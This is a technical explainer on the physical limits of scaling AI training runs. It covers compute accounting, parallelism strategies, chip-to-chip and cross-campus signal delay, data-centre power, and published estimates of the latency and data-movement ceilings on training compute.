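# Physical limits on AI scaling: signal delay, distance and electrical power

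## Training compute, clusters and electrical power

Signal speed, distance and electricity supply limit the size of the computation that trains an AI model. Developers have made their models more capable partly by using more computation to train them, and much of that increase came from running more chips in parallel. The chips must constantly exchange results over cables that signals take time to cross, and each chip draws power and gives off heat. Training runs can therefore stop growing because the chips wait too long for one another or because nobody can supply enough electricity.

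The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A large language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next token. Computation is measured in FLOPs, which are single floating-point operations such as additions or multiplications. A training run is the continuous computation that produces one model's parameters, and a cluster is the set of networked chips that carries it out.

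### One training step

Training repeats the same step for each batch of tokens, which often contains several million. In the forward pass, the software runs the batch through the model's layers in order, with each layer taking the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces predictions. The software then compares these predictions with the tokens that actually came next. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and calculates a gradient for every parameter, meaning how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. An optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments, then updates all the parameters, and the next batch begins.

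During training, each layer of a model must wait for the output of the layer before it, and each new batch must wait until the parameters have been updated. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), a theoretical study of how large training runs can become, treats these two dependencies as the main obstacle to further growth. More chips can speed up the arithmetic inside a layer, but the layers must still run in order. A run on 40 trillion tokens in batches of 20 million takes two million steps, so to finish in 90 days, each step must take less than four seconds on average. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond the critical batch size, extra tokens save few further updates.

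Some methods relax the rule and let different copies of the model update without waiting for each other. In his notes on supercomputer design for AI workloads, Glenn Lockwood points out that these asynchronous methods need extra care to make sure the model still converges, or settles towards a good solution.

### Dividing the work among chips

A large model does not fit on one chip. Lockwood cites an estimate that each parameter needs about 16 bytes of memory during training, because the optimiser keeps a running record alongside the parameter and its gradient. A trillion parameters therefore need about 16 terabytes, the memory of about 200 Nvidia H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. Finishing training in a few months takes far more chips than holding the model does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count four ways to divide the work among them: by data, within layers, by layers and by experts. They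 argue that this list is complete for networks built from matrix multiplications, which account for most of the arithmetic in today's language models.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The copies exchange nothing during the forward pass. In the backward pass, each copy computes gradients only for its own tokens, but the update needs the sum of the gradients from all copies. The chips get this sum through an all-reduce, in which they add up their partial results and each receives the total. The software can start the all-reduce for one layer while it is still calculating gradients for the next, which hides part of the communication time. But as Lockwood describes, every copy must still wait at the end of the backward pass until all the sums are complete.

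An all-reduce requires a minimum amount of traffic. Among N chips, at least N − 1 messages must be sent before any chip can hold the full total, and the other N − 1 chips must then each receive at least one more. With 2(N − 1) messages in all, each chip receives an average of 2(N − 1)/N numbers for every number in the sum. This average is close to two whether the cluster has a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, so the amount of data each chip receives in a data-parallel exchange barely depends on the number of copies of the model.

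Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. Each chip holds a slice of a layer's parameters and calculates part of the result, and the chips have to combine their parts within every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. When developers combine tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, tensor parallelism accounts for over 75% of the bytes moved between processors, according to figures Lockwood cites, and its share rises with model size. Engineers therefore prefer to keep it among chips with the fastest links.

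Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line. Each chip sends its output directly to the next and later receives gradients back from it. The chips exchange modest amounts of data, but a chip with no input sits idle, so developers split the batch into small portions and feed them in one after another.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks one or a few of them for each token. Different chips hold different experts, so in every such layer each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results must travel back. These models are called sparse because each token uses only some of the parameters, while a dense model uses all of them for every token.

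Real training runs combine these methods. In Lockwood's example, tensor parallelism stays inside one server, pipeline parallelism spans 16 servers, and data parallelism extends this arrangement to a thousand servers.

The cost of all this exchange has two parts. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. Latency is the delay before a message or operation completes, however small it is. The time for one message is roughly

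time = latency + message size / bandwidth.

On a link with a latency of 5 microseconds and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second, a one-gigabyte message takes 20,000 microseconds to transfer, so the latency hardly matters. A 50-kilobyte message takes one microsecond to transfer plus five of latency, so ten times the bandwidth would save less than a fifth of the total. Dividing a fixed amount of work among more chips tends to shrink the messages, so as a cluster grows, the main limit on communication can shift from bandwidth, which better cables increase, to latency, which they mostly do not reduce.

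### Counting compute

In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two FLOP. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass, since the software must work out gradients both for the layer's parameters and for its inputs. That adds four FLOP. Total training compute is then about

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

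The formula omits some smaller operations, including part of the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. For a sparse model, the parameter count should include only the active parameters, those the model uses to process a given token.

Under the formula, the same compute can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In the 2022 study that produced the Chinchilla model, DeepMind researchers found that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best result for a given amount of compute. At that ratio, compute is 120 × parameters², so doubling the model's size quadruples the compute. A budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with about two trillion parameters on about 41 trillion tokens.

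Analysts still use the rule of 20 tokens per parameter because it lets them estimate a model's size from its training compute in one line, but it is a modelling convention, and many later models depart from it. Developers often train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run, and sparse models also seem to need more tokens per active parameter. *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* (Nesov, 2026) uses 240 tokens per active parameter for a model with 30 times as many total parameters as active ones. Nesov's figures for a 2026 model, 1.3 trillion active parameters and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, imply roughly 130. Any limit calculated from a ratio of 20 will change if the ratio does.

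Compute also follows from the hardware:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of its chips' peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. The rest is lost while chips wait for data, other chips or repairs. Lockwood uses 40% utilisation for an H100, whose peak is 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025, serves as a test. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, which would yield 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full 16-bit speed. The institute estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which implies a fairly high utilisation of 57%. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶. If xAI did some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, where the H100 is twice as fast, the 5 × 10²⁶ estimate would imply a lower utilisation. Both of Epoch AI's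 estimates rely on public statements by xAI that the institute calls vague, so the compute figure is probably accurate only to within about a factor of two.

According to the identity, using more chips shortens the run proportionally. The 246 million chip-hours take 102 days with 100,000 H100s and 51 days with 200,000. But 246 million chips could not finish in an hour, as the identity implies, because the steps would still have to follow one another and nearly all of the chips would be waiting. Utilisation would collapse, and the identity does not show at how many chips this happens.

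### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, and a gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts. A site that draws one gigawatt for one hour uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh) of energy. The average power of a training run is

average power = compute / (time × FLOP achieved per joule),

where a joule is one watt for one second. The number of chips has dropped out. For a given amount of compute, only the deadline and the efficiency of the hardware matter.

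Epoch AI estimates the energy used to train Grok 4 by starting from the H100's maximum draw of 700 watts. It multiplies this by 2.03 to include other computing equipment, such as network switches, by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, and by three quarters because chips in training rarely draw their maximum. The result is about 1,260 watts per chip and 310 GWh for the run. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by that energy gives 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, about a third of the efficiency implied by the H100's specifications for the chip alone. Over 51 days, 310 GWh is an average of about 250 megawatts (MW). Using the same energy over 102 days would halve the average power.

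The factor of 1.2 is the ratio of facility power to IT power, two measures that are often confused. IT power is what the computing equipment draws. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses, and is 20–50% higher at the large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks. Both figures usually describe capacity, the most a site can draw, while average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. A data centre with 1 GW of IT capacity might have a facility capacity of 1.3 GW and draw between 0.8 and 1 GW on average, and a press release could correctly give any of these figures. One gigawatt is enough to power around a million US homes.

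### The scale reached by late 2026

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The list may be out of date, since the page is undated and also names an older data centre as the largest. Some developer has probably exceeded that figure since. Nesov gives a figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, which Nesov thinks is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. This is an inference rather than a disclosure, but a modest one given how much hardware the leading companies have added since Grok 4.

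The largest single site in Epoch AI's database, as updated on November 23, 2026, is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 1,246 MW and its computing capacity at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any chip's peak speed in H100s. Including cooling and losses, the facility's power would be between 1.5 and 1.9 GW. A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, is second at 1,037 MW. Earlier that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The institute works from satellite images, permits and company filings, and says its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The estimates for the two sites differ by less than that factor, so their order is uncertain, but it is much more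 certain that at least one site has passed a gigawatt.

If all of Colossus 2 trained one model for 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the hardware identity gives a total of about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nine times the estimate for Grok 4. Such a run is unlikely soon because SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

### Why a cap on compute matters for forecasts

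The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The growth has come from more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs beyond roughly nine months to make little economic sense. If the current trend continues, leading developers will reach that length around 2027. After that, more of the growth will have to come from the chips, which will require larger clusters and more power.

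Forecasters care about training compute because capability has tended to rise with it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) describes AI development, in simplified form, as building a large computer, training a model on it to predict a large body of data, and then drawing out the abilities the model has acquired. OpenAI reports that its models' prediction error fell steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to its current systems, and that new abilities appeared along the way.

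Progress in AI depends on more than training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the unusually fast improvement in its 2026 models mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, but OpenAI does not separate the effects of the two. A cap on training compute would therefore slow progress rather than end it, and the size of the slowdown would depend on how far better methods could compensate.

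It is easier to calculate when a cap would start to matter. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it would reach 20 times Grok 4's level less than two years after Grok 4, and a thousand times that level in a little over four. At that rate, a tenfold error in the cap would shift the date by only about 17 months. If growth slowed to 2.5 times a year, reaching the thousandfold limit would take about seven and a half years.

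## How long a signal takes to cross a chip, a rack and a data centre

A message between two chips takes time because the signal cannot travel faster than light and because the chips, switches and software need time to send, forward and receive it. Engineers can greatly reduce the equipment delay, but they can reduce the travel time only by moving the chips closer together or, to a small extent, by using a faster kind of cable. Equipment causes nearly all of the delay inside a rack, but distance can cause most of it across a campus.

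### Travel time

Light crosses one metre of vacuum in 3.3 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). In glass fibre it travels at about two-thirds of that speed, roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, so it takes 5 nanoseconds per metre, or 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) per kilometre. Electrical signals in copper cable travel at a broadly similar speed.

| Distance | Light in vacuum | Light in fibre |
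|---|---|---|
| 3 centimetres (a large chip) | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.15 nanoseconds |
| 2 metres (a rack) | 7 nanoseconds | 10 nanoseconds |
| 500 metres (a large hall) | 1.7 microseconds | 2.5 microseconds |
| 2 kilometres (a campus) | 6.7 microseconds | 10 microseconds |

These are one-way times along a straight line. Real cables are longer because they follow trays and turn corners, and when a request needs a reply, signals must cross the distance twice.

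Signals cross a chip much more slowly than light would, because they pass through many switching circuits and through very thin wires whose resistance slows them. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *flash-comm*, measured how much longer a chip takes to reach the far side of its cache, a fast on-chip memory, than the near side. The difference was 45 nanoseconds on Nvidia's H100, a chip that light could cross and return in about 0.2 nanoseconds. It was 94 nanoseconds on the newer B300, which joins two large pieces of silicon.

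### Delay inside the chip

A chip has to fetch numbers before it can calculate with them. On Nvidia's GB200, a round trip between the processing units and the cache takes about 300 nanoseconds, according to *Every Microsecond Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026). Accessing the chip's main memory takes a few hundred nanoseconds or more.

A complete matrix multiplication takes much longer, even when the matrices are tiny. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed multiplications of different sizes on an A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, using the company's standard software library. Below a certain size, the time stayed at about 4.5 microseconds, long enough for light to travel 900 metres through fibre. This minimum hardly mattered in large training runs of that period, where one multiplication typically took 1 to 10 milliseconds. It would matter if developers split the work into tiny pieces across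 many more chips.

Much of the floor comes from how chips run software. Each operation is normally a separate program, called a kernel. The chip has to start the kernel, spread it over its processing units and wait for the slowest unit to finish before the next kernel can begin. The host computer, which issues the work, can add more delay. *Dion3* (2026), a study of a training method, reports a minimum of about 25 microseconds for an exchange among four H100s, of which the host accounted for 15 to 17. Programmers can avoid most of the host's delay by recording a sequence of kernels once and letting the chip replay it. Wang and colleagues found that an empty kernel replayed this way took 0.8 microseconds on an H100 and 0.5 on a B300.

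Programmers can go further and fuse many operations into one "megakernel". The one in *ForgeMegakernel* (2026) starts once for each token the model generates, and each start takes 9.3 microseconds. The chip's processing units wait only where one calculation needs the result of another. The gains can be large when a chip has little work per operation. Cohere (2026), an AI company, calculated that an H100's memory was fast enough for one of Cohere's models to generate about 470 tokens per second, but a widely used serving program reached 185. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) report in *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?* that their fused kernel ran small models about 50% faster than the leading alternatives.

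The advantage shrinks as the work per operation grows. In a speech-transcription system, *High-Throughput Serving of Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe with Regime-Aware Megakernels and Kernel Fusion* (2026) sets a threshold of 384 tokens per pass for two components, because the fused version becomes slower than separate kernels beyond a certain size. These megakernels show that software can remove much of the delay between operations. However, they all run finished models, so they are weaker evidence about training, where each pass usually contains far more tokens and the backward pass adds steps.

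### Delay between chips

A single message over InfiniBand, a network that often links servers in AI clusters, takes about 1 microsecond. An all-reduce takes longer because the chips combine their results and send the total back to every chip. For eight chips in one server, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a figure of about 10 microseconds, which dates from 2018. In an August 2024 analysis of the limits to AI scaling, Epoch AI calculates 9.2 microseconds, but it assumes that only about three of the eight chips take part in each exchange.

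When the exchange extends over several servers, Epoch AI estimates the minimum delay as

delay = 7.4 µs + 2 × (0.6 µs × N + 5 µs × log₂ M),

where N is the number of participating chips in each server, M is the number of servers and µs stands for microseconds. The first term covers the fixed cost of starting the operation, including the matrix multiplication that precedes it. The logarithm comes from the order in which the servers add their results. Sixteen servers first combine their sums in pairs, which leaves eight partial sums, then four, two and one. That takes four rounds, and the total needs another four to travel back to every server, hence the factor of two.

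Epoch AI applies the formula to a hypothetical cluster in which 2,000 chips divide each layer of a model. The chips form a grid of about 45 by 45, and each all-reduce runs along one row or column. Each server holds an average of 2.75 participating chips, so a row of 45 spans about 16 servers. The delay is then 7.4 + 2 × (1.65 + 20), or about 51 microseconds, of which the rounds between servers take 40. Doubling the number of servers would add 10 microseconds. With 1,024 servers, 64 times as many, the delay would be about 111 microseconds, slightly more than double.

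The constants are rough. In a footnote, Epoch AI builds the fixed term from 6.8 microseconds for the all-reduce and 4.5 for the matrix multiplication, which add up to 11.3 rather than 7.4. The larger value would raise the result to about 55 microseconds. Measurements on real clusters in *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) support the formula's general shape, since the rounds between servers took most of the time in a 128-kilobyte all-reduce.

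Distance accounts for very little of the 51 microseconds. Sixteen servers fit into a few neighbouring racks. Even if each of the eight rounds crossed 20 metres of fibre, light would need only 0.8 microseconds in total. Light could travel through a kilometre of fibre in the 5 microseconds given to each round in the formula.

Distance matters more in the largest clusters. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that Meta designed to join more than 100,000 chips in several nearby buildings. The delay between racks in the same zone of a building is 7 times the delay within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. The paper attributes the increase mainly to switches and longer cables. Cable length is probably a large part of the difference between the last two figures, because the delay doubles even though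 a message to another building passes through only about one more switch than a message to another zone. Epoch AI puts the delay of a modern switch at about 0.5 microseconds, the same as 100 metres of fibre, so six switches would add about 3 microseconds, compared with about 5 for a kilometre of fibre.

### What newer hardware and software have changed

Most of the figures behind these estimates date from 2024 or earlier, when the fastest links usually connected the eight chips in a single server. *Zero-SM NCCL* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that large clusters have two levels of network. Within a group, chips can read and write one another's memory directly over Nvidia's NVLink, at up to 900 gigabytes per second in each direction on recent models. Between groups, messages travel over InfiniBand or Ethernet, at about 50 gigabytes per second for each network adapter. Nvidia's GB200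 NVL72 system extends the NVLink group to 72 chips in one rack.

Shen and colleagues used this system to work out the minimum time for an all-reduce. A chip takes 0.306 microseconds to read its number from the cache and 0.792 to write it into another chip's memory, and the receiving chip takes another 0.306 to read it. They call the total, 1.404 microseconds, the "speed of light", an engineering term for the best that the hardware allows. Light itself would take about 0.02 microseconds to travel through four metres of cable, under 2% of that total.

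The software by Shen and colleagues comes close to the hardware's limit. Every chip sends its numbers directly to all the others, and each chip adds them up, so the number of rounds does not grow with the number of chips. But this multiplies the traffic, so the method suits only small messages. Shen and colleagues also removed the barriers, points where every chip must confirm it is ready before any can proceed, because each took more than a microsecond. Instead, the receiving chip detects from the data itself that it has arrived. With four chips, the average delay for small messages fell from 11.0 to 2.37 microseconds. For the smallest messages, the delay was roughly 1.5 microseconds with two chips, 7% above the hardware's limit, and roughly 2.4 microseconds with 64 chips, about 70% above it.

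Newer chips do not always have shorter delays. Wang and colleagues measured an all-reduce of one kilobyte among eight chips, which took 2.5 microseconds on the H100 and 3.3 on the newer B300. The B300 took 31% longer even though it can write data to other chips at 1.8 times the H100's rate. Both times are far below Epoch AI's older estimate of 10 microseconds. The H100 was already in wide use when Epoch AI published that estimate, so better software probably accounts for much of the improvement.

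Engineers sometimes accept a longer delay in return for other benefits. He et al. moved communication from the chip's processing units to separate copying hardware and network adapters. Each communication operation took longer, but the processing units had more time for arithmetic, and some training runs became up to 15% faster. This trade makes sense as long as training depends more on moving large amounts of data than on the delay of small messages.

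In Epoch AI's example, a row of 45 chips would fit into one 72-chip rack, where a small all-reduce takes about 2.4 microseconds. Adding 4.5 microseconds for the matrix multiplication gives about 7 microseconds instead of 51. But the chips in each column would still sit in different racks, and the calculation alternates between rows and columns, so only about half of the exchanges would be faster. Larger messages would also take longer.

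Exchanges between racks could also be faster, since the formula allows 5 microseconds per round while a single InfiniBand message takes about one. Epoch AI suggests connecting all the servers directly, which would avoid the logarithmic growth but require a more complicated network. Optical circuit switches would reduce the delay by less. They avoid most of the half-microsecond that an ordinary switch adds by using tiny mirrors to steer light between fibres, without converting it into an electrical signal and back. The mirrors take milliseconds to move, so operators have to set the routes in advance and cannot redirect individual messages.

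Manufacturers can also package the optical parts together with the chip. This shortens the electrical path and can save a fraction of a microsecond per link, but its main benefit is lower power use. Hollow-core fibre, in which light travels mostly through air, reduces the travel time from 5 microseconds per kilometre to about 3.3, which is close to the minimum set by the speed of light.

### Where light becomes the floor

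Light takes one microsecond to travel through 200 metres of ordinary fibre. Shen and colleagues calculated an equipment delay of 1.4 microseconds for current hardware, which equals the travel time through 280 metres. An exchange across a 500-metre hall needs at least 2.5 microseconds in fibre, however good the equipment is, so at that distance travel time already accounts for more of the minimum delay than the equipment does.

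Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that a matrix multiplication and the exchange that follows it take 9 microseconds. They think technology like today's could cut this about tenfold at most, to 0.9 microseconds, because that is only several times as long as a single access to main memory. On the GB200, the exchange alone takes longer than 0.9 microseconds even at its minimum, so reaching that figure would require faster chips and links as well as better software. If equipment delay did fall to 0.9 microseconds, travel time would exceed it once the chips were more than 180 metres apart.

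Few exchanges need to be both frequent and long-distance. Chips that divide a layer communicate several times per layer, but copies of the model that process different data are delayed by the network only about twice per batch. If those copies sat at opposite ends of a 2-kilometre campus, two crossings would add 20 microseconds to a step that can last several seconds. Developers can therefore spread the copies out and keep the chips that share a layer close together. The 2,000 chips in Epoch AI's example would fill 28 racks of 72. If 20 metres of fibre could link any two of those racks, light would take 0.1 microseconds to travel between them, about a ninth of the delay left after the tenfold reduction.

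## How delay and data movement cap the size of a training run

Adding chips shortens a training run only while each chip has enough arithmetic to do between exchanges of data. As developers divide the work more finely, moving data takes longer than calculating with it, and utilisation falls. At a much larger scale, delays alone take up all the available time, and extra chips no longer help. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that, for a three-month run on H100s, utilisation starts to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and no run can exceed about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, however many chips it uses. These totals are 40 and 40,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

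### The latency limit

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify a language model to a stack of layers with two matrix multiplications each. The two run in order, as do the layers, so the forward pass contains 2 × layers multiplications in strict sequence. The backward pass contains twice as many. Half of them produce the gradients for the parameters, and other chips can do these at the same time as the rest, which leaves another 2 × layers in sequence. If a multiplication and the exchange that follows it always take at least some minimum delay, then

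time per step ≥ 4 × layers × delay,

however many chips the cluster has. At 20 tokens per parameter, the number of steps is

steps = 20 × parameters / batch size.

The product of the two is the shortest possible run. It has to fit into the time available, so

parameters ≤ (batch size / layers) × training time / (80 × delay).

The study assumes a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, a delay of 9 microseconds and a training run of three months, or about 7.9 million seconds. Each step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which leaves time for 2.2 billion steps. The largest model that can be trained in that time has about 440 trillion parameters, and the rule of 120 × parameters² gives 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a less technical account of the same work, assumes 120 layers and gets about 400 trillion parameters and the same rounded FLOP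 total.

By the same formula, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take at least ten hours, even with unlimited chips. At 20 tokens per parameter, Grok 4's estimated compute corresponds to about 41 trillion tokens, or 10 million steps of 4 million tokens each, and each step would take 3.6 milliseconds.

Since compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, the limit grows with the square of each input:

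compute limit = (3/160) × (batch size × training time / (layers × delay))².

Halving the delay quadruples the limit, and doubling the number of layers cuts it to a quarter. A nine-month run could reach about 2 × 10³² FLOP, nine times as much as a three-month run. Errors in these inputs are also squared, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their result accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. They hold the ratio of batch size to number of layers constant because they expect both to grow at similar rates as models get larger. If batch size can grow much faster than the number of layers, the limit could be many times higher.

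The limit is inversely proportional to the number of tokens per parameter, because more tokens mean more steps for the same compute. At Nesov's ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter, the limit would be 12 times lower, about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Developers could raise it by training larger models on fewer tokens, but Epoch AI considers this implausible because the models would be less capable for the same compute.

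A run at the limit would also need about 9 quadrillion tokens, while Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that even a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at the 2024 H100 rental price of $3.50 per hour.

### Why utilisation falls earlier

As training runs grow, data movement limits them well before signal delay does. Multiplying two square matrices with sides of length d takes about 2d³ FLOP but moves only about 3d² numbers to and from memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the chip has to move twice as much data for each operation. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 can do about 300 multiply-adds in the time it takes to move one byte. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore calculate that its matrices need sides of about 900 or more to keep the arithmetic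 units from waiting for memory.

In larger training runs, each chip tends to multiply smaller matrices. A model with ten times as many parameters needs about 100 times the compute, and therefore about 100 times as many chips to finish in the same time. If the batch size stays the same, each batch requires only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much work per batch. The amount of data each chip has to communicate falls by less than that.

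The same geometry applies to the network. Suppose a server of eight H100s holds a block of a layer's parameters, d numbers wide and d numbers high, and processes b tokens at a time. Each of the two multiplications in a layer takes d²b multiply-adds (a multiplication and an addition) in the forward pass and twice that in the backward pass, or 6d²b in total. The server also takes part in four all-reduces, each of which delivers about two numbers for every number in the sum, so it receives about 8db numbers. Arithmetic grows with the square of d and traffic only with d, so the block has to be wide enough for the arithmetic to take at least as long as the communication:

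d = (4/3) × arithmetic speed / network speed.

For servers of eight H100s linked by InfiniBand, d is about 26,400. Memory speed sets a similar minimum for b of about 590 tokens. A server running at full speed needs about 104 microseconds for one multiplication of this size, compared with the 9 microseconds required by delay alone.

Efficient training also requires a slower schedule than the fastest possible one. With one pipeline stage per layer, developers have to split the batch into at least twice as many portions as there are layers to keep all the stages busy. Each chip performs six multiplications on every portion, so a step takes at least 12 × layers × multiplication time. This is three times the minimum used for the latency limit, so the largest efficient run is one-ninth the size of the largest run under that limit. It would be about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP at 9 microseconds per multiplication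 and about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 104 microseconds.

A developer can go past this threshold by paying for chips that sit idle more of the time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that when bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the cube root, eight times as many chips would run at half the utilisation and still do four times as much work. When delay is the bottleneck, eight times as many chips run at an eighth of the utilisation, so the developer gains nothing.

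### Thresholds for different hardware

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulator that models a chip's memory, the links inside and between servers, and idle time in the pipeline. It compares the possible ways of dividing the work to find the smallest cluster that can train a given model in three months. In the simulations, batch size and the number of layers grow with the model. The threshold is the size of run at which utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

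| Hardware | Dense model (FLOP) | Sparse model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, NVLink bandwidth between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| H100, shorter delays and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

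The H100 has a lower threshold than the older A100 because it needs larger pieces of work to stay busy. A server of H100s calculates about three times as fast as a server of A100s, but its network and memory are only about twice as fast.

For dense models, reducing all delays tenfold raises the threshold fivefold, and extending NVLink bandwidth to the whole cluster raises it twentyfold. Doing both raises it 2,500-fold, because each improvement removes the bottleneck that soon limits the gain from the other. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this combination perhaps unrealistically optimistic and conclude that better connections might raise the threshold at most 100-fold. They expect larger gains from training methods that allow bigger batches or shallower models.

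### Epoch AI's separate estimate

In its August 2024 analysis of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI estimates with 80% confidence that the latency limit lies between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. The range includes Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's result, but Epoch AI uses quite different inputs. The comparison below uses Epoch AI's simplest calculation, in which every exchange stays inside one server.

| Input or result | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Epoch AI |
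|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 4 million tokens | 60 million tokens |
| Training time | 3 months | 9 months |
| Layers | 100 | about 850 |
| Multiplications in sequence per layer | 4 | 8 |
| Minimum time per layer and step | 36 microseconds | 120 microseconds |
| Largest model | 440 trillion parameters | 700 trillion parameters |
| Largest run | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP | 6 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Epoch AI's figures imply about 850 layers, though it does not state the number. It assumes that the number of layers grows with the cube root of the parameter count, so a model of this size would be much deeper than today's. It also counts the multiplications in the attention mechanism, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume can run alongside the others. The larger batch and longer run allow 45 times as many parameters, but the extra layers and longer delays reduce that by a factor of 28. The resulting model is 1.6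 times as large and takes about 2.5 times as much compute.

The estimate falls when exchanges extend beyond one server. In the example with 2,000 chips per layer, each exchange takes about 50 microseconds, which raises the minimum time per layer to 400 microseconds. Epoch AI then puts the largest run at 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, on a cluster of 300 million H100s. The estimate is also uncertain because the full calculation in the appendix counts four exchanges per layer while the main text counts eight, which could change the result fourfold.

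The agreement between the two estimates only modestly supports either one, because Erdil worked at Epoch AI and both calculations use the same 4.5-microsecond measurement and 20 tokens per parameter.

### Uneven routing and congested networks

Nobody has tested these thresholds directly, because a test would take millions of chips. The simulations agree with the formulas, but the two share many assumptions. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave out chip failures and assume that chips calculate and communicate at constant speed. They expect real runs to do worse than their model predicts.

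Their results for sparse models also assume that the router sends the same number of tokens to every expert. If some experts receive more, the chips that hold them take longer and the other chips have to wait. Even with perfect routing, sparse models are harder to train efficiently than dense ones. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that a larger dense model needs more chips but also gives them more arithmetic to do, so utilisation stays fairly stable. Adding experts to a sparse model increases the memory it needs, and therefore the number of chips, without increasing the arithmetic per token. Each chip then has less arithmetic to do while data moves between chips.

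Real networks also slow down when they are busy. *X-MoE* (2025) reports how long the exchange that carries tokens to their experts took on 8 to 1,024 chips of the supercomputer Frontier. The time was fairly stable between 32 and 256 chips and rose sharply beyond that. With 512 and 1,024 chips, some exchanges took more than half a second, over 50,000 times the 9 microseconds in the latency calculation. A rack on Frontier holds up to 256 chips, and the study suggests that traffic between racks was competing with other users' jobs. A company training on its own cluster could avoid much of this, so the measurements show how bad congestion can get, not the minimum delay for future clusters.

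### Utilisation in recent runs

Small delays already add up in clusters of a few thousand chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how engineers trained the language model Apertus on a Swiss supercomputer. The chips made many small exchanges, and the fixed delay in each one slowed training even where the network had bandwidth to spare. The engineers combined the gradients into fewer, larger exchanges and changed how they divided the layers. After these and other changes, training a 70-billion-parameter model kept about 80% of its efficiency per chip as the cluster grew from 32 to 4,096 chips.

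*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a scaling efficiency of about 90% for a 220-billion-parameter sparse model when training expanded from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles on Aurora, an American supercomputer. Tiles are the units into which Intel divides its chips.

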